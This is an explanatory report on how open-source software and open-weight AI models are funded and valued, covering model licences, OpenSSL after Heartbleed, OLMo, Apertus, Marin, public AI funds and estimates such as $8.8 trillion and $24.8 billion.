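| Qwen3 family (April 2025) | Free for everyone |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Free, but very large products must display its name |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Free except for hosts above the revenue threshold |
| MiniMax M2.7 (April 2026) | Only with MiniMax's written permission |

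MiniMax released an earlier model, M2, under the MIT licence in October 2025. M2.7's terms still let researchers and hobbyists use the weights freely, but a small company that wants to build a product must first ask MiniMax for permission, and may well choose Qwen instead. Moonshot charges hosts, which earn money directly from K3, but not most other businesses. It should therefore lose fewer users than MiniMax while still earning revenue from the companies most able to pay.

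### Whether free release is price dumping

Critics in the United States have compared China's free models to dumping. They argue that Chinese companies, with help from the state, give away what American laboratories need to sell, which makes it harder for those laboratories to pay for research.

In trade law, dumping usually means exporting a product for less than it sells for at home. Moonshot's releases do not fit that definition, because it offers the same weights free to everyone. Officials may sometimes use the cost of production as the benchmark instead, and a free copy of an expensive model falls below it. By that standard, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron models are dumped too. An extra copy of a file costs almost nothing to make, so a price of zero is not in itself evidence of unfair pricing.

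The price charged for running the models is a better test. Liang told 36Kr that DeepSeek tried neither to sell at a loss nor to make excessive profits. In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of its service. The chips would have cost about $87,000 to rent, and the day's traffic would have brought in about $562,000 if every user had paid the full price of its R1 model. Actual revenue was much lower, because many people used DeepSeek for free and others paid reduced rates. The figures leave out training and salaries, but the full price appears to have been well above the cost of running the model.

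A company that sells below cost to drive out rivals must raise its prices later to recover its losses. Open weights make this difficult. If Moonshot tripled its prices, hosts could go on selling the models it had already released. But Moonshot could withhold the weights of its next model once rivals had given up on training their own, and the old weights would become less useful each year. The danger is therefore greatest for companies that train open or cheap models and have no other income. OpenAI and Anthropic are still investing heavily in new models.

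Moonshot seems to want revenue before it sells shares to the public, rather than to ruin its rivals. It asks hosts for a fee that raises the price of using K3, and it sells K3.1 Pro for as much as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.1 Sol. An attempt to ruin rivals is a more plausible explanation for DeepSeek's unrestricted releases, which bring it no fees from hosts, though DeepSeek's motive may simply be the one Liang gave.

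American officials also accuse Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3 and of acquiring Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation and attributes it to changes in the model's design. If the officials are right, Anthropic unwillingly paid for part of K3's development, and the complaint is about free-riding on a closed model rather than the price of an open one.

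## OpenSSL, OLMo and Apertus: when no company has a reason to pay

Chip makers pay for Linux drivers because the drivers help sell their chips, and Moonshot publishes models partly to impress investors. Other software benefits thousands of companies, but no company benefits enough to pay for it alone. The best-known example is OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In April 2014, security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone who contacted an affected server read pieces of its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

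### Why wide use brought OpenSSL no money

Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had 11 developers who donated much of their time, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the next Heartbleed bug lurking*. The foundation that handled its contracts employed one full-time developer. It had received $2,000 in donations the year before and had never earned more than $1 million in a year from consulting and support. According to ACM Queue, $2,000 buys about 20 hours of a good programmer's time, and OpenSSL had more than half a million lines of code.

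Companies did pay for some work. Most of the foundation's income came from contracts to add particular features, according to a news story reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, but no money went towards reviewing the code.

Suppose a company needs OpenSSL to run on an unusual processor. The work costs $50,000 and is worth $80,000 to that company, so it pays, even though others can use the result. Now suppose a thorough review of the code costs $1 million and would save each of 100,000 companies $100. The review is worth $10 million in total, but no company would pay more than $100 for it, and each can hope the others will pay.

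OpenSSL also couldn't rely on users to fix the problems that bothered them, the way Apache did. The Heartbleed bug didn't stop anyone's website from working, so the companies that used OpenSSL had no particular reason to look for it.

eWeek's *Will Open-Source Money Prevent the Next Heartbleed?* reported that donations reached only $9,000 in the days after the disclosure. Steve Marquess, the foundation's president, wrote that OpenSSL needed at least six full-time people, and that the companies and governments that took it for granted should pay for them. OpenSSL took several years to reach that number.

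| Date | People working full-time | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2014 | 1 | Contracts for particular features |
| March 2015 | 4 | Linux Foundation grant, donations, commercial work |
| August 2023 | 8 | Support contracts |

The 2015 figure comes from an interview Marquess gave to KrebsOnSecurity (2015), and the 2023 figure, which includes managers and administrators, comes from the project itself. OpenSSL (2023) explained that sponsorship varied too much from year to year for the project to hire anyone. Since 2020 its main income had come from support contracts, and it had just over 70 of them. Some customers wanted fixes for old versions that OpenSSL no longer maintained for the public. Others wanted a certificate, under their own brand, that their products met a US government standard for encryption. OpenSSL ended up with a business much like Red Hat's, because it can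 refuse both services to companies that don't pay.

### Pooled corporate funds and public money

The 2015 grant came from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a pooled fund that the Linux Foundation set up after Heartbleed. xstore.co.za's *Heartbleed finally results in some resources for OpenSSL* (2014) put the fund at about $4 million over three years. The fund paid for two OpenSSL developers and a security audit. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the call for Werner Kochs everywhere* adds that it also supported NTP, which synchronizes computers' clocks, and OpenSSH, which engineers use to control remote machines.

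Lerner and Tirole thought companies would need a consortium like this to pay for something that benefits all of them. But any company could leave and still use the software. The funding was short-term, as OpenSSL's developers had expected.

A government can avoid that problem by funding projects through taxes. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had given more than €24.6 million to over 60 open-source projects by June 2026, according to Nestor's *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (2026). That is roughly €400,000 per project, enough to pay a few engineers for a year or so. But a third of the more than 500 open-source maintainers the agency surveyed received no pay for that work, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025).

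Public funding shifts the free-rider problem to governments, since German taxpayers pay for code that France and the United States also use. A European fund would spread the cost more widely. OpenForum Europe's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Public Support Letter* (2026) asks for at least €350 million over seven years. The EU's open-source strategy of June 2026 has a budget of €2 billion over the same length of time. dri.es' *Europe turns to Open Source for independence* points out that Europe spends €264 billion a year, mostly on proprietary American technology. The strategy's yearly budget is about 0.1% of that.

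Even so, sums like these can make a real difference to software. OpenSSL went from neglected to adequately staffed by adding seven people. But a language model needs far more money before anyone can use it.

### OLMo: a foundation, the US government and Nvidia

OLMo is the main American attempt to publish everything about a language model, including its training data and code. Its developer, Ai2, is a non-profit institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Allen's company and later his estate funded it. Ai2's largest funder today is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*.

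In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 a further $152 million over five years, $77 million of it from Nvidia, for open models for science. Nvidia has an interest in the project because the money helped build a cluster of Nvidia chips. MiniMax, one of the smaller Chinese developers, spent more than the full $152 million on research and development in the first nine months of 2025.

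Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) makes an economic case for openness. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes on exploratory work and the rest on the final model. Suppose an effort costs $10 million. A company that publishes only the weights shares what the last $1.8 million produced, and another laboratory may have to repeat much of the other $8.2 million of work. If published experiments spare that laboratory half of the exploratory work, it saves $4.1 million. The estimate is Ai2's own and doesn't apply to every model, but anyone who trains models would benefit from such a saving, while ordinary users would gain much less.

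OLMo's performance has been modest. Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced the third generation in November 2025, and an improved version followed in December. Ai2 told GeekWire that Meta's small Llama 3.1 took 2.5 times as much chip time per token to train as the new base model. But Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo's post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant), wrote on leaving Ai2 that the models were "obviously" far from the frontier, even compared with others of their size. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* he added that fully open methods for post-training were falling further behind.

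Ai2 then lost many of the people who had built OLMo. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary" and that the board had to consider whether donations were best spent on it. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former staff, including the core of the OLMo team, had joined Microsoft. People familiar with the matter told the site that Ai2's main funder was replacing its yearly budget with grants for specific proposals, and would probably favour applied work over building models. The funder said its plans were still in development.

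Career signalling worked against Ai2. OLMo's developers had shown their skill publicly in their published work, and Microsoft hired them to build its own models. Companies that hired Linux volunteers, by contrast, usually paid them to keep improving Linux.

Ai2 has continued without them. In October it released software for training models with around a trillion weights. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes this software as a core system behind the next generation of OLMo. The five models Ai2 released on 30 November are much smaller, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, and are intended for researchers who study how models learn.

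### Apertus and Marin: a public supercomputer and a gift of chips

The Swiss state pays for Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, train it on a public supercomputer called Alps and publish the data, code and weights under Apache 2.0. The latest version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion weights, and can also process images. Public AI promises Apertus 2 in "months, not years" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

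Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its users have other priorities. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents so that the text never reaches a commercial provider, and a news outlet in Basel uses a tool built on it to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to CSCS (2026).

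The largest fully open model so far, Marin's newest, depends on donated computing. Marin began at Stanford University and now belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit organisation. The model has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The charitable foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin's small team grew from one full-time employee to ten in a year (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). It finished the main stage of training on 5 November (Dial, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, 2026), and post-training comes next.

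A common rule of thumb allows a rough comparison of how much computing these models took:

*operations = 6 × weights used for each token × training tokens*

| Model | Weights used for each token | Training tokens | Operations (trillion trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, largest version | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 |
| Apertus 1.5, larger version | 70 billion | about 17 trillion | 7.1 |
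| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 |

The estimate for Marin is close to the 2.7 trillion trillion operations its developers planned to run on 11 Nvidia systems of 72 chips each, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). Apertus took almost three times as much computing as Marin because it uses all its weights for every token.

Marin's developers have measured their lag only for Snowball, an earlier and smaller model. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months between open-weight and closed models. Fully open models therefore probably trail the best closed ones by more than a year.

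Snowball was also the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. One trained it to correct its own mistakes, and another worked on the post-training software. Volunteers can contribute this kind of work once somebody has paid for the chips.

### The case for public AI

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies will not supply open models as a full public good. Training is expensive, so the strongest open models come from companies that can stop releasing them or tighten their licences at any time. The data and methods that make a model useful often stay secret, and the weights are of no use until somebody pays for inference. The paper compares open models to a library of free books so large that nobody can find one without hiring a guide.

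Tan and Vincent want governments, universities and non-profits to fund post-training, hosting and collecting data from users, as well as the first training run. They think regulation can't replace this funding, because rules may prevent harm but don't give anyone a model to use. Both belong to the Public AI Network, so they are advocates as well as researchers.

Meta and Moonshot both tightened their terms in 2026, which supports the warning about companies. But other companies kept publishing open weights, so people who wanted them still had plenty of choice that year.

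The argument about inference is weaker because inference, unlike the weights, is not a public good, and hosts already compete to sell it. A government might still subsidise it for researchers who can't afford it, as CSCS does for Swiss academics, or run it locally to keep documents private, but these reasons concern fairness and security rather than free-riding. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that companies such as Meta would gain from publicly funded inference. The free-riding argument applies fully to training data, code and records of failed experiments, which cost money to produce and nothing to copy.

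### Cost, delay, control and duplication

Cost is the most serious objection. The European Commission has allocated €50 million from its main research programme to open AI models, according to a document from the Council of the EU. Nvidia's agreements to rent computing power, part of which supports its open models, will cost it up to $8 billion in a single year. A government could spend more, but it would have to keep spending, because a model loses much of its value once better ones appear.

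Public projects are also slow. Ai2 won its award in August 2025, but its new cluster didn't come online until May 2026. Apertus took ten months to go from its first version to version 1.5, while Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 after three months.

Whoever pays for a model may also influence it. A government might press for a model that avoids criticising it, or choose contractors for political reasons. Tan and colleagues reply that CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the body that sets standards for the web show that shared institutions can resist such influence. Publishing the training data also helps, because critics can check what went into the model. Private donors pose a similar risk, as Ai2 found when its main funder's priorities changed.

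Critics also ask why taxpayers should pay for another general-purpose model when Alibaba, Amazon and Google already give theirs away. Download counts give their argument some support. Tan and colleagues count about 6 million monthly downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in May 2025, against 29,000 for a comparable OLMo model. Public money duplicates the companies' work least when it pays for what they leave out, such as published training data or ability in a particular language. Sweden, for example, trained a model because ChatGPT was poor at Swedish.

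### Training on computers pooled over the internet

People who can't afford a data centre could combine the computers they have, but sending data between them is slow. Chips that train a model together normally exchange their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, that means sending 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If each site works alone for 100 steps between exchanges, the delay averages 1.6 seconds per step. Compressing the adjustments shortens the delay further but may make the training worse.

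In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers on three continents. By March 2026 another group had trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and described it as the largest model trained in this way. By the same rule of thumb, training it took about 0.5 trillion trillion operations, a fifth as many as Marin's new model needed.

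Pooling makes scattered chips usable, but somebody still has to buy them and pay for the electricity. The network rewarded Covenant's participants in cryptocurrency for their work.

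## What free software and open models are worth

OpenSSL encrypted traffic for websites around the world in a year when it received $2,000 in donations, so payments for free software are a poor measure of its usefulness. Economists normally value a product by multiplying its price by the quantity sold, but open-source software has a price of zero and nobody counts the copies. Researchers have instead estimated what the software would cost to write, what similar products sell for, or how much it adds to the economy. Their estimates range from millions to trillions of dollars.

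### From $4.15 billion to $8.8 trillion

The best-known figures come from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a working paper that Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou published in January 2024. They estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source code once would cost $4.15 billion, and that it would cost $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the code had to write its own copy.

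To find out which programs companies use, the researchers first drew on two datasets, according to The Stack. Census II, which the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers released in 2022, lists open-source components inside companies' products. BuiltWith scans nearly nine million websites to identify the software they run on. Census II covers 261.7 million lines of code and BuiltWith covers 82 million, according to the blog post *Code for Free, Worth Trillions* (2025).

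They then estimated what each program would cost to write, using a formula called COCOMO II that software engineers had derived from past projects. The simplest version of the formula is:

*months of one person's work = a × (thousands of lines of code)^b*

The exponent *b* is slightly above 1 because a bigger program takes more work per line. In an early version of the formula, *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 1.05 for a small, experienced team. With those values, a 10,000-line program takes about 27 person-months and a 20,000-line program about 56. If a programmer costs $8,000 a month, the shorter program costs about $215,000.

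Hoffmann and colleagues estimated programmers' pay from salaries in the 30 countries with the most GitHub users, according to Heise's *Harvard study*. Their total of $4.15 billion is about $12 per line of code.

*The Value of Open Source Software* gets its larger figure, $8.8 trillion, by multiplying the cost of writing each program by the number of companies using it, as the programmer Chad Whitacre explains in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (2024). The result is about 2,100 times the cost of writing every program once, so the average program, weighted by cost, has about 2,100 companies using it. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding the $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion, which is the basis for the claim that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source.

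That sum mixes a one-off cost with a yearly one. A company that rewrote a program would not have to write it again the next year. If the rewritten code lasted five years, the rewriting would cost about $1.8 trillion a year, and companies would spend roughly 1.5 times what they spend now, not counting maintenance.

The estimates also depend on whose wages the formula uses. *Revealing the Trillion-Dollar Impact of Open Source Software* puts the cost of writing the code once at between $1.22 billion and $6.22 billion. The larger estimate uses the same wages, so it should vary in proportion, from about $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

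The estimate depends even more on the count of users. Go code accounts for more than $5 trillion of the $8.8 trillion. JavaScript comes second with less than a quarter of Go's value to users, although the Go code would cost only slightly more to write ($803 million against $758 million). Whitacre was surprised that Go appeared at all, since it was not among the ten most popular languages in the GitHub ranking that the paper cites. If the data overstate how many companies use a few large Go programs, the total could be too high by trillions.

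Other choices make the total too low. Hoffmann and colleagues left out operating systems, including Linux and Android. Villa (2024), in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, says the data do not seem to include web browsers either. He cites an earlier estimate that Debian, a version of Linux with many other programs, would have cost $1 billion to $2 billion to recreate in 2000. That one product, 20 years earlier, would have cost a quarter to a half of the $4.15 billion.

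### The 3,000 developers behind most of the value

Hoffmann and colleagues also used GitHub records to see who wrote the code. About 3,000 people, or 5% of the developers, accounted for 93% of the cost of writing it and 96% of its value to users. The Decoder's *Study* quotes their explanation that these people contributed to many projects, not just a few very valuable ones. Apache was similar on a smaller scale, with 15 people making most of the changes.

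Divided among these developers, the cost of writing the code comes to about $1.3 million each, which is several years' pay for a good programmer. The value to users comes to about $2.8 billion each. No employer would have paid that much, because hiring someone else to write the same code would have cost a tiny fraction of it.

The finding is more useful for deciding where to send money. A fund that wanted to support most of the widely used code would need to reach a few thousand people. Paying 3,000 people $150,000 each would cost $450 million a year, about 0.013% of what companies spend on software. But the records show only who wrote the code in the past, and a project may most need people to review code or take over from someone who is leaving.

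### What companies would do without the free program

The $8.8 trillion figure rests on the assumption that every company would write its own copy. Suppose that 1,000 companies use a free program that costs $50,000 to write. If each company wrote its own, the total would be $50 million. Hoffmann and colleagues' two figures differ for the same reason.

But a company would write its own copy only if it gained more than $50,000 from the program. Suppose that 100 of the companies gain $80,000 each and the other 900 gain $3,000 each. Only the first 100 would write their own copies, and the rest would go without. Together the companies gain $10.7 million from the program, so the $50 million is almost five times their benefit.

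A software vendor could also write the program once and sell it, at a price that would depend on competition. If two competing vendors each spent $50,000 writing a program and won 500 customers, they could cover their costs by charging $100, not counting selling and support. A vendor with no competitor would earn more by charging the 100 most eager customers just under $50,000 than by charging everyone $3,000.

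| What happens if the free program disappears | Loss to the 1,000 companies |
|---|---|
| Someone rewrites it once and the companies share the cost | $50,000 |
| Two competing vendors sell it for $100 | $100,000 |
| One vendor sells it for about $50,000, and 900 companies go without | $7.7 million |
| Every company writes its own copy | $50 million |

In the third case, almost $5 million of the loss is the vendor's profit. The companies are worse off by that amount, but the economy as a whole is not. The economy loses the $2.7 million that the other 900 companies would have gained, plus the $50,000 spent on writing the program again.

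In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated only $177 million for the case of a single seller. Whitacre thinks that case is much closer to what would happen without open source, and concludes that companies would spend almost nothing extra on software.

He is right that companies would buy most of these programs instead of writing them, but $177 million is too low to be the whole cost. A seller that earned that much each year would need more than 23 years to recover the $4.15 billion needed to write the code. Sellers with few competitors also charge far more than their costs, as Microsoft did for Windows.

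Heise reports that 96% of codebases contain open-source software. If that software were sold, a company whose product includes 300 free components would also have to negotiate 300 prices and licences, and would probably use fewer components. Total spending would therefore likely be well above $177 million and far below $8.8 trillion, but the published estimates do not narrow the range further.

### What Apache's users would have paid

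Another approach is to use the price of a commercial product that does the same job. In 2014, Shane Greenstein and Frank Nagle used this method to estimate that the copies of the Apache web server in use in the United States in 2013 were worth between $2 billion and $12 billion. That was 1.3% to 8.7% of the value of all the packaged software that American businesses owned, according to *Measuring the Cost of Open Source Software Innovation on GitHub* (Santiago Calderón, Guci and colleagues, 2022).

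If a million servers ran Apache and a commercial equivalent cost $2,000, the method would give Apache a value of $2 billion. This is more realistic than assuming that every user would write their own web server, but it still assumes that every user would pay $2,000. Some would do without, and others would switch to another free server, such as Nginx. Apache alone is therefore worth less than the estimate if other free servers remain available, and the estimate makes more sense as a measure of what free web servers are worth together.

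Greenstein later returned to the subject with more data in *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, written with Murciano-Goroff and Zhuo. The paper examined web servers at more than 200,000 medium-sized and large American organisations between 2001 and 2018. It found that official statistics missed more than $4.5 billion of value, which is within the earlier range, and that the amount varied with an organisation's age, size, industry and location. Both estimates are more dependable than the trillion-dollar one because they concern one kind of product with known commercial alternatives. Neither can be scaled up to all open-source software, because much of it has no close commercial equivalent.

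### Open source in the national accounts

When companies write software for their own use and never sell it, government statisticians value it at what it cost to produce and count that as investment. *From GitHub to GDP*, by Korkmaz, Santiago Calderón and colleagues, applies the same rule to open source, building on earlier work by Carol Robbins and others.

They collected 7.6 million open-source projects from GitHub and counted the lines that 3.2 million contributors added each year. They used an early version of the COCOMO formula to convert lines into months of work, then multiplied the months by a monthly cost covering pay and overheads. They used contributors' profiles to assign the work to countries.

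By this method, the United States invested $37.8 billion in open-source software in 2019. American businesses and non-profit organisations invested $448 billion in software of all kinds that year, including $71.2 billion in software they wrote for themselves. A 2022 version of the research put the open-source figure at $36.2 billion.

Korkmaz and colleagues also estimated that the open-source software the country had accumulated by 2019 was worth $74.3 billion. They added up each year's investment and subtracted an allowance for code becoming obsolete. Investment had grown so quickly that a single year's work equaled half of this total.

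Assuming that the projects were harder to write raised the estimates by less than 4%. The bigger uncertainty is whether the lines represent work, since some projects on GitHub contain data files or documentation that a program generated. By the formula above, a project with 100,000 such lines would count as about 25 years of one person's work, even if a computer produced them in a minute. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out projects hosted elsewhere, those whose licence GitHub's software did not recognise, and the work of Americans who did not give a location.

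The breakdown by sector is less reliable than the total. Korkmaz and colleagues attributed $10.3 billion to universities and $6.4 billion to businesses, but could assign only about 12% of contributors to a sector. Academics may be more likely to name their employer on GitHub. In the Linux kernel, where Corbet tracks employers more closely, companies do most of the work.

A measure of cost also doesn't reflect whether anyone uses the code. A program that 1,000 companies rely on counts the same as an abandoned student project of the same length. That is appropriate for national accounts, which record investment before anyone knows how well it will turn out, but it means the $37.8 billion is an estimate of the investment in open source, not its value to users.

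### The European Commission's estimate

Blind, Böhm and colleagues (2021) estimated in *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware*, a study for the European Commission, that companies in the EU invested about €1 billion in open-source software in 2018 and that the European economy gained €65 billion to €95 billion. They also predicted that a 10% increase in contributions would raise GDP by 0.4% to 0.6% a year and lead to more than 600 additional technology start-ups (European Commission, *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source*, 2021).

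These two results appear to be the same estimate, expressed once as a share of GDP and once in euros. The EU's GDP was about €15.9 trillion in 2018, when the United Kingdom was still a member, and 0.4% to 0.6% of that is €64 billion to €95 billion. The euro figure therefore seems to be the predicted gain from 10% more contributions, although people often quote it as the value of all open-source software in Europe.

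Either way, the implied return is hard to believe. If €1 billion pays for a year's contributions, 10% more would cost about €100 million, and a gain of €65 billion would be 650 times the cost. An estimate like this relies on a statistical link between contributions and GDP. But a country with a growing technology industry will have both more programmers who contribute and a larger economy, even if the contributions themselves add little. European companies also benefit from code written elsewhere, so counting only European contributions overstates their return.

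Villa, who works on policy for open-source software, reports that the study still helped persuade EU officials that open source benefits European companies and is not just a hobby or an American project. OpenForum Europe, one of the two organisations that carried out the study, now campaigns for a public fund to support open-source maintenance.

### Why the estimates differ so much

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
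|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, one seller | Sales if one company rewrote the widely used code | $177 million |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, one rewrite | Cost of writing the widely used code once | $4.15 billion |
| Murciano-Goroff and colleagues | Value of US web servers missing from statistics | over $4.5 billion |
| Greenstein and Nagle | Price of equivalents to Apache in the US, 2013 | $2–12 billion |
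| Korkmaz and colleagues | Cost of one year's new open-source code in the US | $37.8 billion |
| Blind and colleagues | Gain to the EU economy, 2018 | €65–95 billion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, every company | Cost if each user wrote its own copy | $8.8 trillion |

Some of these differences come from which code each study counts, not from its method. Korkmaz and colleagues' estimate of what the United States spent on open source in one year is nine times Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of what it would cost to rewrite all the widely used open-source code in the world. Both can be roughly right, because Korkmaz and colleagues count every project they could find on GitHub, most of which have few users.

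The largest gap between the estimates comes from different assumptions about what would happen without the software. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same programs, wages and formula to get both $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion, and changed only how many times each program would have to be written. For a government deciding whether to pay for maintenance, the lower figure is the relevant cost. The benefit is what users would lose if the code stopped working, which none of these estimates measures directly.

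### What users pay for open and closed models

Open-weight models are easier to value in one respect, because hosts charge for running them and customers can choose a closed model instead. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) used price and usage data from OpenRouter, which connects customers to hosts. Nagle, who also worked on the Apache and $8.8 trillion estimates, is affiliated with the Linux Foundation as well as MIT.

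The table shows averages for May to September 2025, except for the prices, which are for the summer.

| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 79% | 21% |
| Share of revenue | 96% | 4% |
| Price per million tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |

Over the whole period, closed models cost about six times as much as open ones. Competition among hosts explains much of the price difference. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five services sold Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

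Closed models scored a little higher than open ones on the tests Nagle and Yue used. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, open models scored about 90% as high. The time they took to match the best closed score on that test fell from an average of 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

Customers sometimes chose a closed model that scored lower on tests and cost more. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science questions and coding problems, and cost $0.18 per million tokens compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but customers still used GPT-4.1 far more. Among models with similar prices and scores, customers used open ones 63% to 88% less than closed ones, though the gap was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

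### How Nagle and Yue reached $24.8 billion

Nagle and Yue calculated how much customers could have saved by switching from closed to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that an open model beat on both price and test score. They assumed that all customers of those closed models switched to the better open one and that other customers stayed with the model they had.

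Often several open models qualified. Total spending on OpenRouter would have fallen by 57.4% if customers had moved to the one with the highest score, by 70.6% if they had moved to the one with the best score for its price, and by 80% if they had moved to the cheapest. OpenRouter's customers were on course to spend about $182 million in 2025, so a 70.6% reduction would have saved them about $128 million.

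To apply this to everyone who buys access to models, Nagle and Yue estimated the size of the whole market in three ways.

| Basis for the estimate | Market in 2025 | Saving at 70.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures | $35.1 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Tokens that Google said it had processed | $42.7 billion | $30.2 billion |
| OpenAI's estimated sales of access | $60.4 billion | $42.6 billion |

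They prefer the first, which produces the $24.8 billion estimate. OpenRouter's $182 million is about 0.5% of that market, so they assumed almost $200 of savings elsewhere for every dollar they could calculate from data.

The size of the market is partly a forecast. Menlo's survey put spending at $8.6 billion for the first half of 2025, and Nagle and Yue reached $35.1 billion for the full year by assuming that spending would keep growing exponentially. Three quarters of the total therefore falls in the half-year after the survey. If spending had been the same in both halves, the saving would have been $12.1 billion.

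They also had to assume that other customers buy the same mix of models as OpenRouter's. Nagle and Yue argue that this makes their estimate cautious, because people who use a site for comparing models are probably more willing than others to try open ones, so the rest of the market may have more to gain from switching. Their argument is reasonable for the number of customers who could switch, but less so for how much each would save, because large companies often negotiate discounts with closed developers.

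If so many customers moved, hosts would need many more chips and might charge more until they had them. Closed developers would probably cut their prices to keep customers, who could then save money without switching.

### What open models had already saved

Nagle and Yue also asked what would happen if open models disappeared. Each customer would move to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. Spending would rise by only 1% to 3.5% of the market, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year.

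This is at most a twentieth of the $24.8 billion. One reason is that few people used open models, so few would have to pay more. Another is that closed developers also sell cheap models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, so a customer who lost access to an open model could often find a closed one for not much more.

The same cheap closed models weaken the larger estimate. If a company pays $2.00 for an old closed model when a newer closed one can do the same work for $0.30, it could get most of the possible savings without switching to an open model. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers could save some of the money by moving to better closed models, but they do not say how much. The $24.8 billion is therefore better read as the cost of using outdated or overpriced models than as the value of open ones.

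However, the smaller figure leaves out some of the benefits of open models. It holds closed models' prices fixed, but those prices might be higher without open competitors. It also excludes fine-tuned models and what developers learn from one another's releases. Nagle and Yue think these benefits could be larger than the ones they measured.

### What the benchmarks miss

The main objection to the $24.8 billion estimate is that customers may have good reasons to pay more for closed models. A business might care about how often a model invents facts, how well it follows instructions, or whether it can hold a large company responsible when something goes wrong. The tests that Nagle and Yue used measure none of these well. They also compared models separately on each test and averaged the results, so an open model could count as better because it answered science questions well, even for customers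 who wanted help with programming. Finally, they assumed that an open model would need the same number of tokens as a closed one for the same work, but some models write much longer answers than others.

Switching also takes effort. Suppose a company sends 10 billion tokens a month to GPT-4.1. At $2.00 per million it pays $20,000, and with Qwen it would pay $1,800. If rewriting and testing its software for the new model costs $30,000, it recovers the money in less than two months. A company that uses 100 million tokens a month would save only $182 a month and would need almost 14 years. That $182 counts as an unrealised saving, even though the second company is making a reasonable choice by staying with GPT-4.1.

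Nagle and Yue accept much of this. They describe their estimate as the value customers put on everything except price and test scores. If well-informed customers turn down a saving of $24.8 billion, what they are paying for must be worth at least that much to them.

Not all of these customers are well informed, though. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed using an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model could send data to China even when it ran on their own computers. Others had probably not noticed that a better model had come out. Better information could save these customers money, but Nagle and Yue could not separate them from the customers who knew what they were paying for.

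Customers' choices suggest that models differ in ways the tests do not capture. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter data with records from Microsoft's cloud business. A new Sonnet model from Anthropic took customers mainly from older Sonnet models and hardly any from other developers. Programmers mostly chose models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role-play were content with much weaker ones. Most companies that used several models still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one of them.

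### Usage shares since the summer of 2025

Demirer and colleagues tracked OpenRouter until December 2025. Open models' share of tokens grew until August and then declined, staying below 30% throughout. Yet the number of companies hosting models rose from 27 to 90 during the year, and open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same scores. More competition among hosts was evidently not enough to win over most customers.

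Both studies ended before the main open releases of 2026. Kimi K3 and Amazon's Ergo gave customers stronger open models, but some of the new models were no longer cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, cost as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, so the sixfold price gap describes 2025 rather than a lasting feature of open weights.

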